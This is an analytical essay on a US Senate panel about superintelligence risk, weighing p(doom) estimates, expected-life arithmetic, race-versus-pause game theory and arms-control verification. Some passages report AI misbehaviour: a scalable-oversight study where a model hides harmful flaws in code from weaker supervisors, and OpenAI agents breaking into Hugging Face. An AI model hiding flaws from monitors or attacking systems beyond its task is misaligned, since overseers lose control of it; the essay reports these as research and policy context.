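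Krueger and Crawford both think that self-improving AI may come soon, but they disagree about what happens next. In his statement, Crawford assumes that whoever builds a self-improving system will be able to use it. Tegmark said that the winner "gets the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth". If Tegmark is right, there is no benefit in being first, and fast self-improvement adds to the danger because it leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong. But if Crawford is right, a country that holds back for fear of losing control may needlessly give its rival a permanent advantage. Both arguments hold even if China is dangerous, so proving that it is would not settle the disagreement.

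Krueger's answer to people who ask "what about China?" was that the US government had never tried telling Beijing that AI could kill everyone and that both countries had to stop. He called the belief that nothing can be done "the myth of inevitability" and had named his new nonprofit Evitable in response. After the panel, he wrote that he did not think of China as an enemy and that the language of China hawks reminded him of the months before the Iraq war. He added that even people who do see China as a mortal enemy should keep talking to it.

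This is a good reply to anyone who says an agreement is impossible, but not to Warner, who was attacking a policy that needs no agreement. When reporters put the same question to Sanders as he presented the bill in March, he said that "in a sane world" the leaders of the United States and China would sit down together so that nobody built a technology that could destroy humanity. But the conditions for ending his moratorium concern American laws on safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment, and none concerns China. The freeze would begin at once, whether or not Beijing had agreed to anything, and it would be odd for the United States to give up its own building programme before negotiations start.

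Two points weaken Warner's objection, though they don't remove it. The bill's ban on hardware exports would almost certainly have covered China, which has no law like the one Sanders wants. This would have been stricter than Trump's policy. Reuters reported during the Beijing summit in May that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. If Crawford and Mast are right that China depends on smuggled American chips and on copying American models, slowing American AI development would also give China less to copy.

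China would still have its own chips and engineers, and its models were close behind American ones. Mahmood's testimony cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Daily Wire's September 2026 column *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* points out that Chinese laboratories will keep improving unless Beijing accepts and enforces similar limits, and that Sanders had not explained why it would.

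### Bessent's own talks with China

On 14 May, seventeen days after his post about Sanders, Bessent was in Beijing discussing AI guardrails with Chinese officials. David Lawder's Reuters report, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), described the plan as a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government from misusing the most powerful models. Bessent said the talks would not be happening if China were ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then take it to the world.

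He was not flatly contradicting himself. He had objected to anyone but the United States setting the standard, and by his account the United States was setting it. The subject was also narrower, since both governments can want to keep a hacking tool away from terrorists without limiting what either builds.

Butler's "No" to collaborating with China on AI applies to Bessent's protocol as much as to Sanders's panel. The worry about theft applies more strongly to the official talks, because officials who discuss how to protect a powerful model may have to reveal something about how it works, which the panelists did not have to do. Grogan's complaint about legitimacy also applies to the talks, although a government can get concessions in return for the legitimacy it confers. The case against the moratorium doesn't apply, since two governments can talk while both keep building.

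Brendan Steinhauser's view is closest to the approach behind the official talks. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. He told Axios that the Communist Party was obviously an adversary and that the government must talk to it "from a position of strength". Bessent made a similar argument in New York in June, saying the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". That argument gives Washington a reason to talk but also a reason never to slow down, whereas Krueger and Tegmark wanted the talks to lead to a slowdown.

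## Does a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe justify a global agreement?

Krueger and Tegmark wanted a slowdown because they thought disaster was likely. Sanders has argued that a much smaller chance is reason enough. The day after the panel he recorded an interview with Jon Lovett, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, which came out on 3 May as Pod Save America's *Bernie vs. the Robots* (2026). Lovett raised the number, saying he did not like the odds when people spoke of "only a 10% chance" that AI destroys humanity. Sanders agreed, saying that either he was nuts or a 10 per cent chance that the whole world might be destroyed meant "we might want to get to work to prevent that". He added that this had nothing to do with competing against China and that the answer was "coming together". The published transcript has no speaker labels, but one reply opens with the host's first name, so it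 is fairly clear who said what.

Krueger had made a stronger version of the argument on the panel. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he said that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "insane" and unlike anything people had faced before, and that "we absolutely need to stop it". Sanders's version is easier to defend, because getting to work on a danger is a smaller demand than stopping the technology.

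By December Sanders was making the case without giving a probability. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". Without some idea of the odds, that reasoning would justify banning almost any new technology, so the source of the 10 per cent figure matters.

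### Where the panel's numbers came from

Sanders took his figure from Geoffrey Hinton, and Common Dreams gives it in full as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. Krueger told the panel that Hinton personally believes the risk is more like 50 per cent, "a coin flip", and lowers it only because other experts are less worried. Hinton had said much the same in public in 2024. His public figure therefore combines his own view with other people's, so Sanders could not fairly count Hinton and those other experts as independent sources.

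Tegmark estimated a different risk, the chance that people "end civilization as we know it" if they press on with completely unregulated AI, and said it was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". He based this on a paper that he said his group had recently published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. He did not give its title, but it was almost certainly *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three colleagues at MIT in 2025.

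The paper is about whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Many researchers hope to control very capable systems with a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Tegmark and his colleagues had models play games that imitate this task. In one, a model hid a harmful flaw in computer code and another tried to find it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should take about ten points out of eleven. They calculated that if the strongest system was 400 points ahead of the first supervisor, the best chain would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game, 14 per cent in a game of bluffing, and 10 per cent or less in the code game and a simulated war.

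Those are poor odds for a plan that companies might rely on, but they describe how supervision fares in games, not how likely a catastrophe is. To get from the games to a catastrophe, Tegmark has to assume that the stronger system would try to do serious harm, that the games resemble real supervision, and that no other safeguard would catch the problem. He has elsewhere put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent based on this work. The paper supports him on how hard supervision will be, but much of the 90 per cent comes from the assumptions.

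Krueger's own figure was above 50 per cent, and he immediately added, "That's if we don't do anything." Conditions like this explain part of the disagreement between experts. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 60 per cent if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they act. If that person thinks governments are equally likely to do either, their overall estimate is 35 per cent. They could honestly answer 60, 35 or 10, depending on how the question is worded.

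People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios collected several in September 2026. Elon Musk's was about 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had given 10 to 25 per cent. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had said 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". They were not all estimating the same event, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control.

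The time span varies too. That same month Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent "within the next decade", according to Common Dreams. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. The lower end of Hinton's estimate, 10 per cent over three decades, is about a third of that.

### What surveys of researchers found

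Krueger said that multiple surveys showed that "most AI experts", meaning people who publish at the top conferences, put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. He cited the surveys because he did not want the case to rest on a few famous names.

In the best-known of these surveys, the California research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. In a third version, limited to the next hundred years, it was 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38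 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

So "most" is true of only one question, and by a very small margin. An accurate version of Krueger's claim would still be alarming. A large minority of the people who publish this research, perhaps half, think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it leads to extinction or something comparable.

These estimates are less reliable than the percentages make them look, though. Extinction caused by a loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the whole category, yet the researchers asked only about that kind gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording should not double a well-founded estimate. Wording had an even larger effect on the same survey's forecasts of automation. Researchers expected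 machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116.

About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which may have tilted the sample towards the worried or the enthusiastic. The researchers also answered in 2023, before companies had released AI agents that work for hours on their own, and long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These developments might have raised their estimates.

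A smaller survey published in 2025 helps to explain the spread. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Overall, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual academic term for the shared drives that Omohundro described. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. People who are already worried are more likely to read the arguments, so this doesn't show that knowing them makes people worry.

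Professional forecasters give much lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The institute later paid worried and sceptical participants to spend weeks studying each other's arguments, but they ended almost as far apart as they began, with the worried group at around 20 per cent and the sceptical group at around 0.1 per cent.

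The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take them seriously, but it comes mostly from questions about the next few months or years. They have also done badly on AI. In the same tournament, they expected a machine to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and the specialists said 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. People can underestimate progress without underestimating danger, but someone who thinks superintelligence is far away will usually give a low chance of extinction by 2100.

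Ten per cent is a common estimate among people who build these systems, higher than the typical forecaster's and lower than Krueger's, but the evidence does not establish that it is the right number.

### The argument in full

Neither Sanders nor Krueger set out the argument step by step. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. If governments carry on as they are, there is about a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.
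2. A chance that high of a harm that large is worth a great deal of effort and expense to reduce.
3. No country can reduce it enough alone, because a system built in another country could kill people everywhere.
4. A global agreement would reduce the risk by enough to be worth what it costs.

Therefore governments should try to make a global agreement.

The panel spent most of its time on whether the danger is real. Hardly anyone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction will dispute that reducing it is worth a lot, and Xue's proposal for safe zones was based on the need for other countries' help. The panel paid the least attention to whether an agreement would work and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, although the case for an agreement depends on this as much as on the other claims. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is an excellent reason to look for ways to reduce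 the risk, but it doesn't show that a particular agreement would do so.

### Counting expected lives

A simple calculation shows how the pieces fit together. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all of them, the expected number of deaths is 10 per cent of 8.2 billion, or 820 million. In this example either nobody dies or everybody does, so 820 million is an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, rather than a forecast.

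A treaty should be credited only with the amount by which it reduces the 820 million expected deaths. Suppose a fairly good treaty, which some countries join late and some companies evade, lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 8. Expected deaths would fall to 656 million, a reduction of 164 million.

The treaty would also do harm, partly by delaying useful inventions. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would lead to medicine that prevents a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. A three-year delay means 18 million, and the treaty's benefit of 164 million lives is about nine times as large. But if the medicine would prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay means 30 million more deaths, and a treaty that delays the medicine by more than about five and a half years does more harm than good.

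The calculation counts the deaths of an 85-year-old and a baby equally, although the baby loses far more years. It leaves out everyone who would have been born had humanity not gone extinct, and many philosophers think these people matter most. It also leaves out poverty, political freedom and the chance of war. If the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control that people survive, there may be no deaths to count, even though the loss would be enormous.

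### Why 10 per cent is not a remote chance

Some arguments about extinction deserve suspicion because they rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a gigantic harm. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic to torture a trillion trillion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always make the threat big enough to outweigh your doubt. Anyone who reasons only by multiplying will hand over the wallet, but a sensible person will refuse, partly because nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a billion trillion.

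The 10 per cent argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability or an exaggerated harm. Ten per cent is not far below the one in six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, and the calculation above counts only people who are alive today. Even if the right figure were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 82 million lives, about as many as died in the Second World War.

Governments already act on smaller chances of much smaller disasters. In February 2025 astronomers estimated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4, large enough to wreck a city, had about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. An international warning network had already alerted governments, because its threshold is 1 per cent. Within weeks, further observations reduced the estimate to nearly zero.

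The astronomers calculated their 3 per cent from measurements of an orbit and knew which further measurements would improve the estimate, but nobody has an equivalent method for calculating the risk from superintelligence.

However, the argument can still depend on tiny probabilities when a single measure barely changes the risk. The risk itself may be 10 per cent, but one meeting between scientists might lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point. By the same arithmetic, that would save 82,000 expected lives, but nobody could tell whether the true effect was a thousandth of a point, a millionth, or nothing. The argument is much more convincing for measures that would plausibly make a visible difference.

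### If the number is only a guess

Hinton readily admits that his figure is uncertain. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" from "gut feeling". Sanders used the number in his opening speech without this warning.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, so this objection isn't serious. The treaty that removes a fifth of the risk but loses 18 million lives by delaying medicine would save more lives than it loses, on average, whenever the original risk is above about 1.1 per cent. On these assumptions, it is worthwhile at Hinton's 20 per cent, the surveyed researchers' 5 per cent and the AI specialists' 3 per cent. It isn't worthwhile at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because the expected benefit falls to about 6 million lives.

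So a supporter of the treaty only has to defend a risk above about 1 per cent, which is much easier than defending 10 per cent. They need to persuade people who think the risk is well under 1 per cent, not those who would lower Hinton's 10 per cent to 5.

A guess can also be too low. Someone who says the odds are unknowable has no more reason to act as if they were zero than as if they were 50 per cent. Not knowing is a reason to gather better information, through tests and incident reports, before making irreversible decisions.

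### Critics who reject the premise

Other experts share LeCun's view that the danger is close to imaginary. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast recorded five days after the panel, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of it and mocked most of what they heard. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna directs research at an institute that studies AI's social effects. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University. None of the three supports the AI industry, so their objections have nothing in common with Bessent's.

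They made a few good points. Bender noticed that Sanders moved from what might happen "if AI becomes smarter than human beings" to the claim that rich men "are now building" a runaway train, which turns a possibility into a statement of fact with no probability attached. Bender also asked about the scientists who reject the whole idea, and Sanders's opening speech indeed quoted none of them. Hanna recalled that participants at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forums were asked for their p(doom), so senators had at least come across such numbers already.

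Maréchal went too far in the other direction when she spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that such fears are "cuckoo". The surveys show that researchers are divided, and a substantial share put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

Her better complaint was that the panelists treated AI itself as making the decisions, when people build it, deploy it and profit from it. Hanna similarly thought the focus should be on which important systems people connect AI to. They are right that people make these choices, but that supports an agreement as much as it counts against one, because a treaty can only bind people. AI can still be dangerous when the danger comes from human decisions, as when OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face because engineers had set them running in an environment that leaked.

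Bender also disliked the comparison with nuclear treaties. In those treaties, she said, governments made promises about their own weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have them promise to control private companies. That would be harder, but governments have made such promises before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nearly all of which were made by private companies.

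The disagreement is about the first premise. If superintelligence is a fantasy, a treaty to ban it wastes diplomats' time and distracts politicians from the lost jobs and surveillance that Bender, Hanna and Maréchal care about. None of them gave a probability when discussing Sanders's opening speech, though "nonsense" suggests one far below 1 per cent. At that level the argument for a treaty fails by its own reasoning, as it does for the superforecasters.

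### What delay would cost

Tegmark said AI could help cure cancer and lift everyone out of poverty. If he is right, slowing it down means some people will die of cancer who would otherwise have lived. Supporters of a pause tend to mention these benefits as a happy outcome without counting their delay as a harm.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised this worry, made the strongest version of the objection in 2026. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Unless medicine changes radically, everyone now alive will die, mostly of ageing. If superintelligence could bring that change, people alive today might rationally accept quite a high risk of catastrophe to get it sooner.

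The argument is logically sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Bostrom deliberately counted only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also cares whether there are people in the year 2500 has a strong reason to wait, because a ten-year delay would hardly affect them and extinction would prevent them from ever living. The patient in his comparison also consents to the operation, whereas a handful of companies would be imposing the risk on everyone. Even Bostrom finds that, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, and then pause briefly to make it safe.

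The harm from delay also depends on what an agreement forbids. Tegmark wanted governments to stop superintelligence but let cancer research continue with AI that is "narrow and controllable". Such a treaty would delay medical progress far less than a halt to all new data centers, which Sanders wants in the United States. But separating the two kinds of AI is difficult, because the systems most useful to medical researchers may be the general ones that worry Krueger.

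### When the same reasoning favours racing

The catastrophe in an argument of this form need not be extinction. A senator who sees a 10 per cent chance that China will use advanced AI to dominate the world permanently could use that as the first premise and conclude that the United States must build faster. Mark Warner has a similar view. The Hill's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him saying of the contest with China that "this is one where we can't lose".

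Even someone who fears only extinction can favour racing. Suppose the risk is 12 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 8 per cent if a careful one does. The careful company should then try to build it first. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whom Common Dreams quoted in September, said that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it, partly for money and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers.

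This reasoning has two weaknesses. Every company can think of itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. Hurrying also makes the careful company less careful. If the race adds six percentage points to everyone's risk, the careful winner creates a 14 per cent chance of disaster, which is worse than the 12 per cent from a careless company that took its time. Whether racing helps therefore depends on how much safety companies give up for speed, and the 10 per cent figure doesn't measure that.

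Lovett put Warner's objection to Sanders on the podcast. Sanders replied, "This is not a race with China," and repeated that the two countries could compete and still cooperate on safety. Lovett pointed out that if the United States slowed down and China didn't, the danger would remain. Sanders answered that the moratorium was "not the end" and went back to the warnings from Nobel Prize winners. Those warnings support the claim that the danger is real, which Lovett had already accepted. They don't help with his question, because a danger that several countries can create is a much stronger reason for a joint slowdown than for one country to slow down alone.

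### Acting without knowing which action

Sanders's proposals changed faster than his estimate of the risk. He told Lovett he wanted scientists from several countries to "develop some protocols", which he suspected might eventually become "something like an international treaty". He admitted the details were "a little bit over my head". Eleven days later, in a statement from his office on the US-China talks, he asked Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. By September he was promising legislation to ban it and to pause AI development.

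All of these proposals may be good, but the chance of catastrophe was about 10 per cent each time, so a government cannot use that figure to choose between them. It needs to know how far each measure would reduce the risk, how likely it is to work, and what it would cost.

Sharing research on how to detect deception by AI might lower the risk only from 10 per cent to 9.5. In the illustrative calculation, that would save 41 million expected lives, a quarter of what the treaty achieves, but it would delay no medicine and require no ban. A government could do it first and negotiate the treaty afterwards. So the argument strongly supports modest cooperation with few drawbacks, but it supports a global ban with serious drawbacks only if there is good evidence that the ban would work.

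A treaty could also make things worse. If careful developers obeyed it while careless ones secretly carried on, the risk might rise from 10 per cent to 11, adding 82 million expected deaths. Someone who takes a 10 per cent risk seriously should therefore care a great deal about whether the United States and China could each detect cheating by the other.

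## Can rivals who distrust each other agree to limit AI?

Tegmark said a shared fear of losing control could replace trust. In Pekingnology's transcript, Sanders mentions Reagan and Gorbachev first, and Tegmark then explains why he thinks they succeeded. The Soviet Union knew that attacking the United States with nuclear weapons would be suicide, he said, and "We knew that they knew, and vice versa." He expected the same with superintelligence once security officials in both countries understood that nobody could win the race. Neither government wants to be overthrown, so each would hold back for its own sake and want everyone else to do the same.

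For an agreement to limit AI to work, both governments must believe in the danger, and each must know that the other does. The comparison with nuclear deterrence may also make the choice look easier than it is. A Soviet leader could be almost certain that the Americans would fire back, but an official who thinks superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe may also see a 90 per cent chance of getting through the race safely, perhaps as the winner.

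### A game with two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when Tegmark's claim holds. Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs here are illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each gets 0, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If either country races, there is also a chance of catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead.

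| What the countries do | No risk of catastrophe | 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 10 for the racer, −5 for the other | −1 for the racer, −14.5 for the other |
| Both race | 0 each | −10 each |

With no risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −5 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 0, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. People who call a treaty hopeless usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind.

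If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a country that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected value of −1. If both countries hold back, each gets 4, so neither gains by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. But if one country races, the other can expect −10 if it races too and −14.5 if it holds back, because it then loses the race and the catastrophe may still happen. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

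The dilemma turns into an assurance game at a risk of about 5.5 per cent, where the payoff for racing alone drops to 4. Above that, the greater the danger, the less confidence each side needs in the other. At a 6 per cent risk, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 89 per cent likely to do the same. The confidence it needs falls to 47 per cent at a 10 per cent risk, and to 20 per cent at a 20 per cent risk. So fear can replace a good deal of trust, as Tegmark said, but each side still needs some confidence in the other.

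The countries may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 10 per cent and Beijing at 2 per cent, Beijing expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone and will race. If Washington knows this, it should race too, even though it expects a terrible result for both. Tegmark therefore cannot prevent a race by persuading only Americans.

Inspections help differently, by reducing the expected gain from cheating. Suppose one country races in secret and the other has some chance of discovering it in time to race too, which would leave both with the payoff for a two-sided race. With no risk of catastrophe, a country does better by complying than by cheating once the chance of discovery exceeds 60 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, where the game is barely still a prisoner's dilemma, a chance of discovery a little over 5 per cent is enough.

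### How large is the prize?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against a treaty. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling the idea "fanciful". He argued that a government convinced that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous will also believe it is powerful enough to decide who dominates the world.

The game shows why this is a good objection. If racing alone is worth 50 instead of 10, holding back together becomes stable only when the risk exceeds about 31 per cent. But a government that takes superintelligence so seriously may also think a catastrophe would be far worse than −100. At −1,000, the required risk falls to about 4 per cent. So a government has to judge both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with how good it would be to win.

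Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises both the risk of war between great powers and the risk of losing control. They conclude that a government that cares most about survival should prefer cooperation, and they call the situation a trust dilemma.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. It does not take a side on how large the danger is. When the value of being first appears to outweigh the risks, both countries tend to accelerate. When the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on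 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a moratorium could be in each country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries, with little doubt about what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply that both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if the other does. If it is worse than that, a country should pause even if its rival races.

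Pausing alone is never the best choice in the simpler game above, but it can be in the paper's game. There, a country that "pauses" is still competing, only more carefully, and has about an 18 per cent chance of beating an equally capable country that races. Even when both countries pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence. This kind of pause is closer to careful development than to the prohibition that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute wants. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the institute. The authors' evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is also weaker than they suggest. It includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

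In their model, a growing lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause but the country behind less willing, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. This is awkward for Bessent's view that China would talk only as long as the United States stayed ahead.

### Is the race inevitable?

Krueger, who called inevitability a myth, told Sanders that the main obstacle to an agreement was "a lack of interest and a lack of will". Tegmark blamed AI lobbyists for spreading the belief that nobody can stop the race, and compared them to an invader who tells people that fighting is pointless.

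In an assurance game, the belief that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling, because a country that is certain of it should race too, however much it fears the result. Vice President JD Vance seems to have reasoned this way when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his reply that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His uncertainty is a reason to find out what China would do, not an argument that the United States would gain by racing alone.

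But Krueger's phrase does not fit every case. If both governments put the risk at 1 per cent, each would gain by racing under the game's original payoffs, and better communication would not change that. They would need to change their minds about the risk or find a way to detect cheating.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of a race to superintelligence. American officials may therefore be reacting to a decision Beijing has not made. However, Roussel and colleagues cite an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. As a company, Alibaba does not make policy for China, but Beijing almost certainly knew about the announcement.

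As far as the public record shows, Krueger was right that Washington had never asked Beijing to stop. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two governments reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed then that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did this when relations were poor, which modestly supports Krueger's view that more is possible.

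Some of the people racing to build AI also want a way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, since it seeks only the ability to slow down.

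### What Reagan and Gorbachev signed

Fear of retaliation kept both sides from firing nuclear weapons, but Tegmark's history leaves out that this fear did not stop them from building more. By 1986 they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. To limit the weapons themselves, they needed rules that each side could check.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two leaders signed in December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, then let the other's inspectors count them, watch workers destroy them, and return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

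Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans could scan large containers as they left the factory, because the factory made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's. The American plant, at Magna in Utah, belonged to a private company.

Butler's objection that the Soviets broke their agreements has some merit. The Soviet Union built a huge radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence, and admitted the breach in 1989. American strength also helped produce the INF Treaty, because the medium-range missiles that the United States began putting in Europe in 1983 gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

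But the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had declared, with American inspectors watching. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

### The weapons the Soviets hid

The hardest case for Tegmark is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it in a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

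In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. The programme was still running while Gorbachev was negotiating over missiles.

The Soviet Union had as much reason as anyone to fear an epidemic, and its own people had died in an accident, but this shared interest was not enough to stop its weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they were in an assurance game but were wrong about what the other side was doing, and inspections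 might have corrected the mistake. They may also just have wanted the weapons.

So during the same years, the same government carried out a treaty that had inspectors and broke one that had none. This is good evidence for verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. But inspectors were not the only difference between the treaties. A missile is large and has few peaceful uses, whereas a laboratory that makes a weapon can look much like one that makes a vaccine, and AI has more in common with the laboratory.

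### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Inspectors would have to enter private companies, but this has precedents. The Soviet inspectors in Utah watched a private company's plant, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that governments already monitor many private sites continuously. A data center is more sensitive to inspect than a rocket factory, though, because it holds the secrets of its owner and many customers.

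The same chips can train a dangerous model or run a chatbot that answers a student's questions. The draft treaty would address this partly by limiting how quickly chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on far fewer, so slower connections would hamper training more than ordinary use.

AI models are harder to limit than missiles because they can be copied. A dismantled missile is gone, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on other computers. IFP reports that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. A country could therefore obey a limit on training and still get a powerful model by stealing one. It could also promise to delete a model and keep a copy.

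Negotiators would also have to decide what to ban. Engineers can measure a missile's range, but nobody knows how much computation it takes to create an AI system that people cannot control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. The strictest would forbid anything above 10^24 calculations, while the two most lenient would allow up to 10^27, a thousand times as many.

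Any limit on computation would soon be too high. IFP estimates that developers may be reducing the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of ten or more each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with 10^24 calculations what takes 10^27 today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would subject more and more computers to it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

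*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether countries can verify compliance. Most researchers working on verification start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months.

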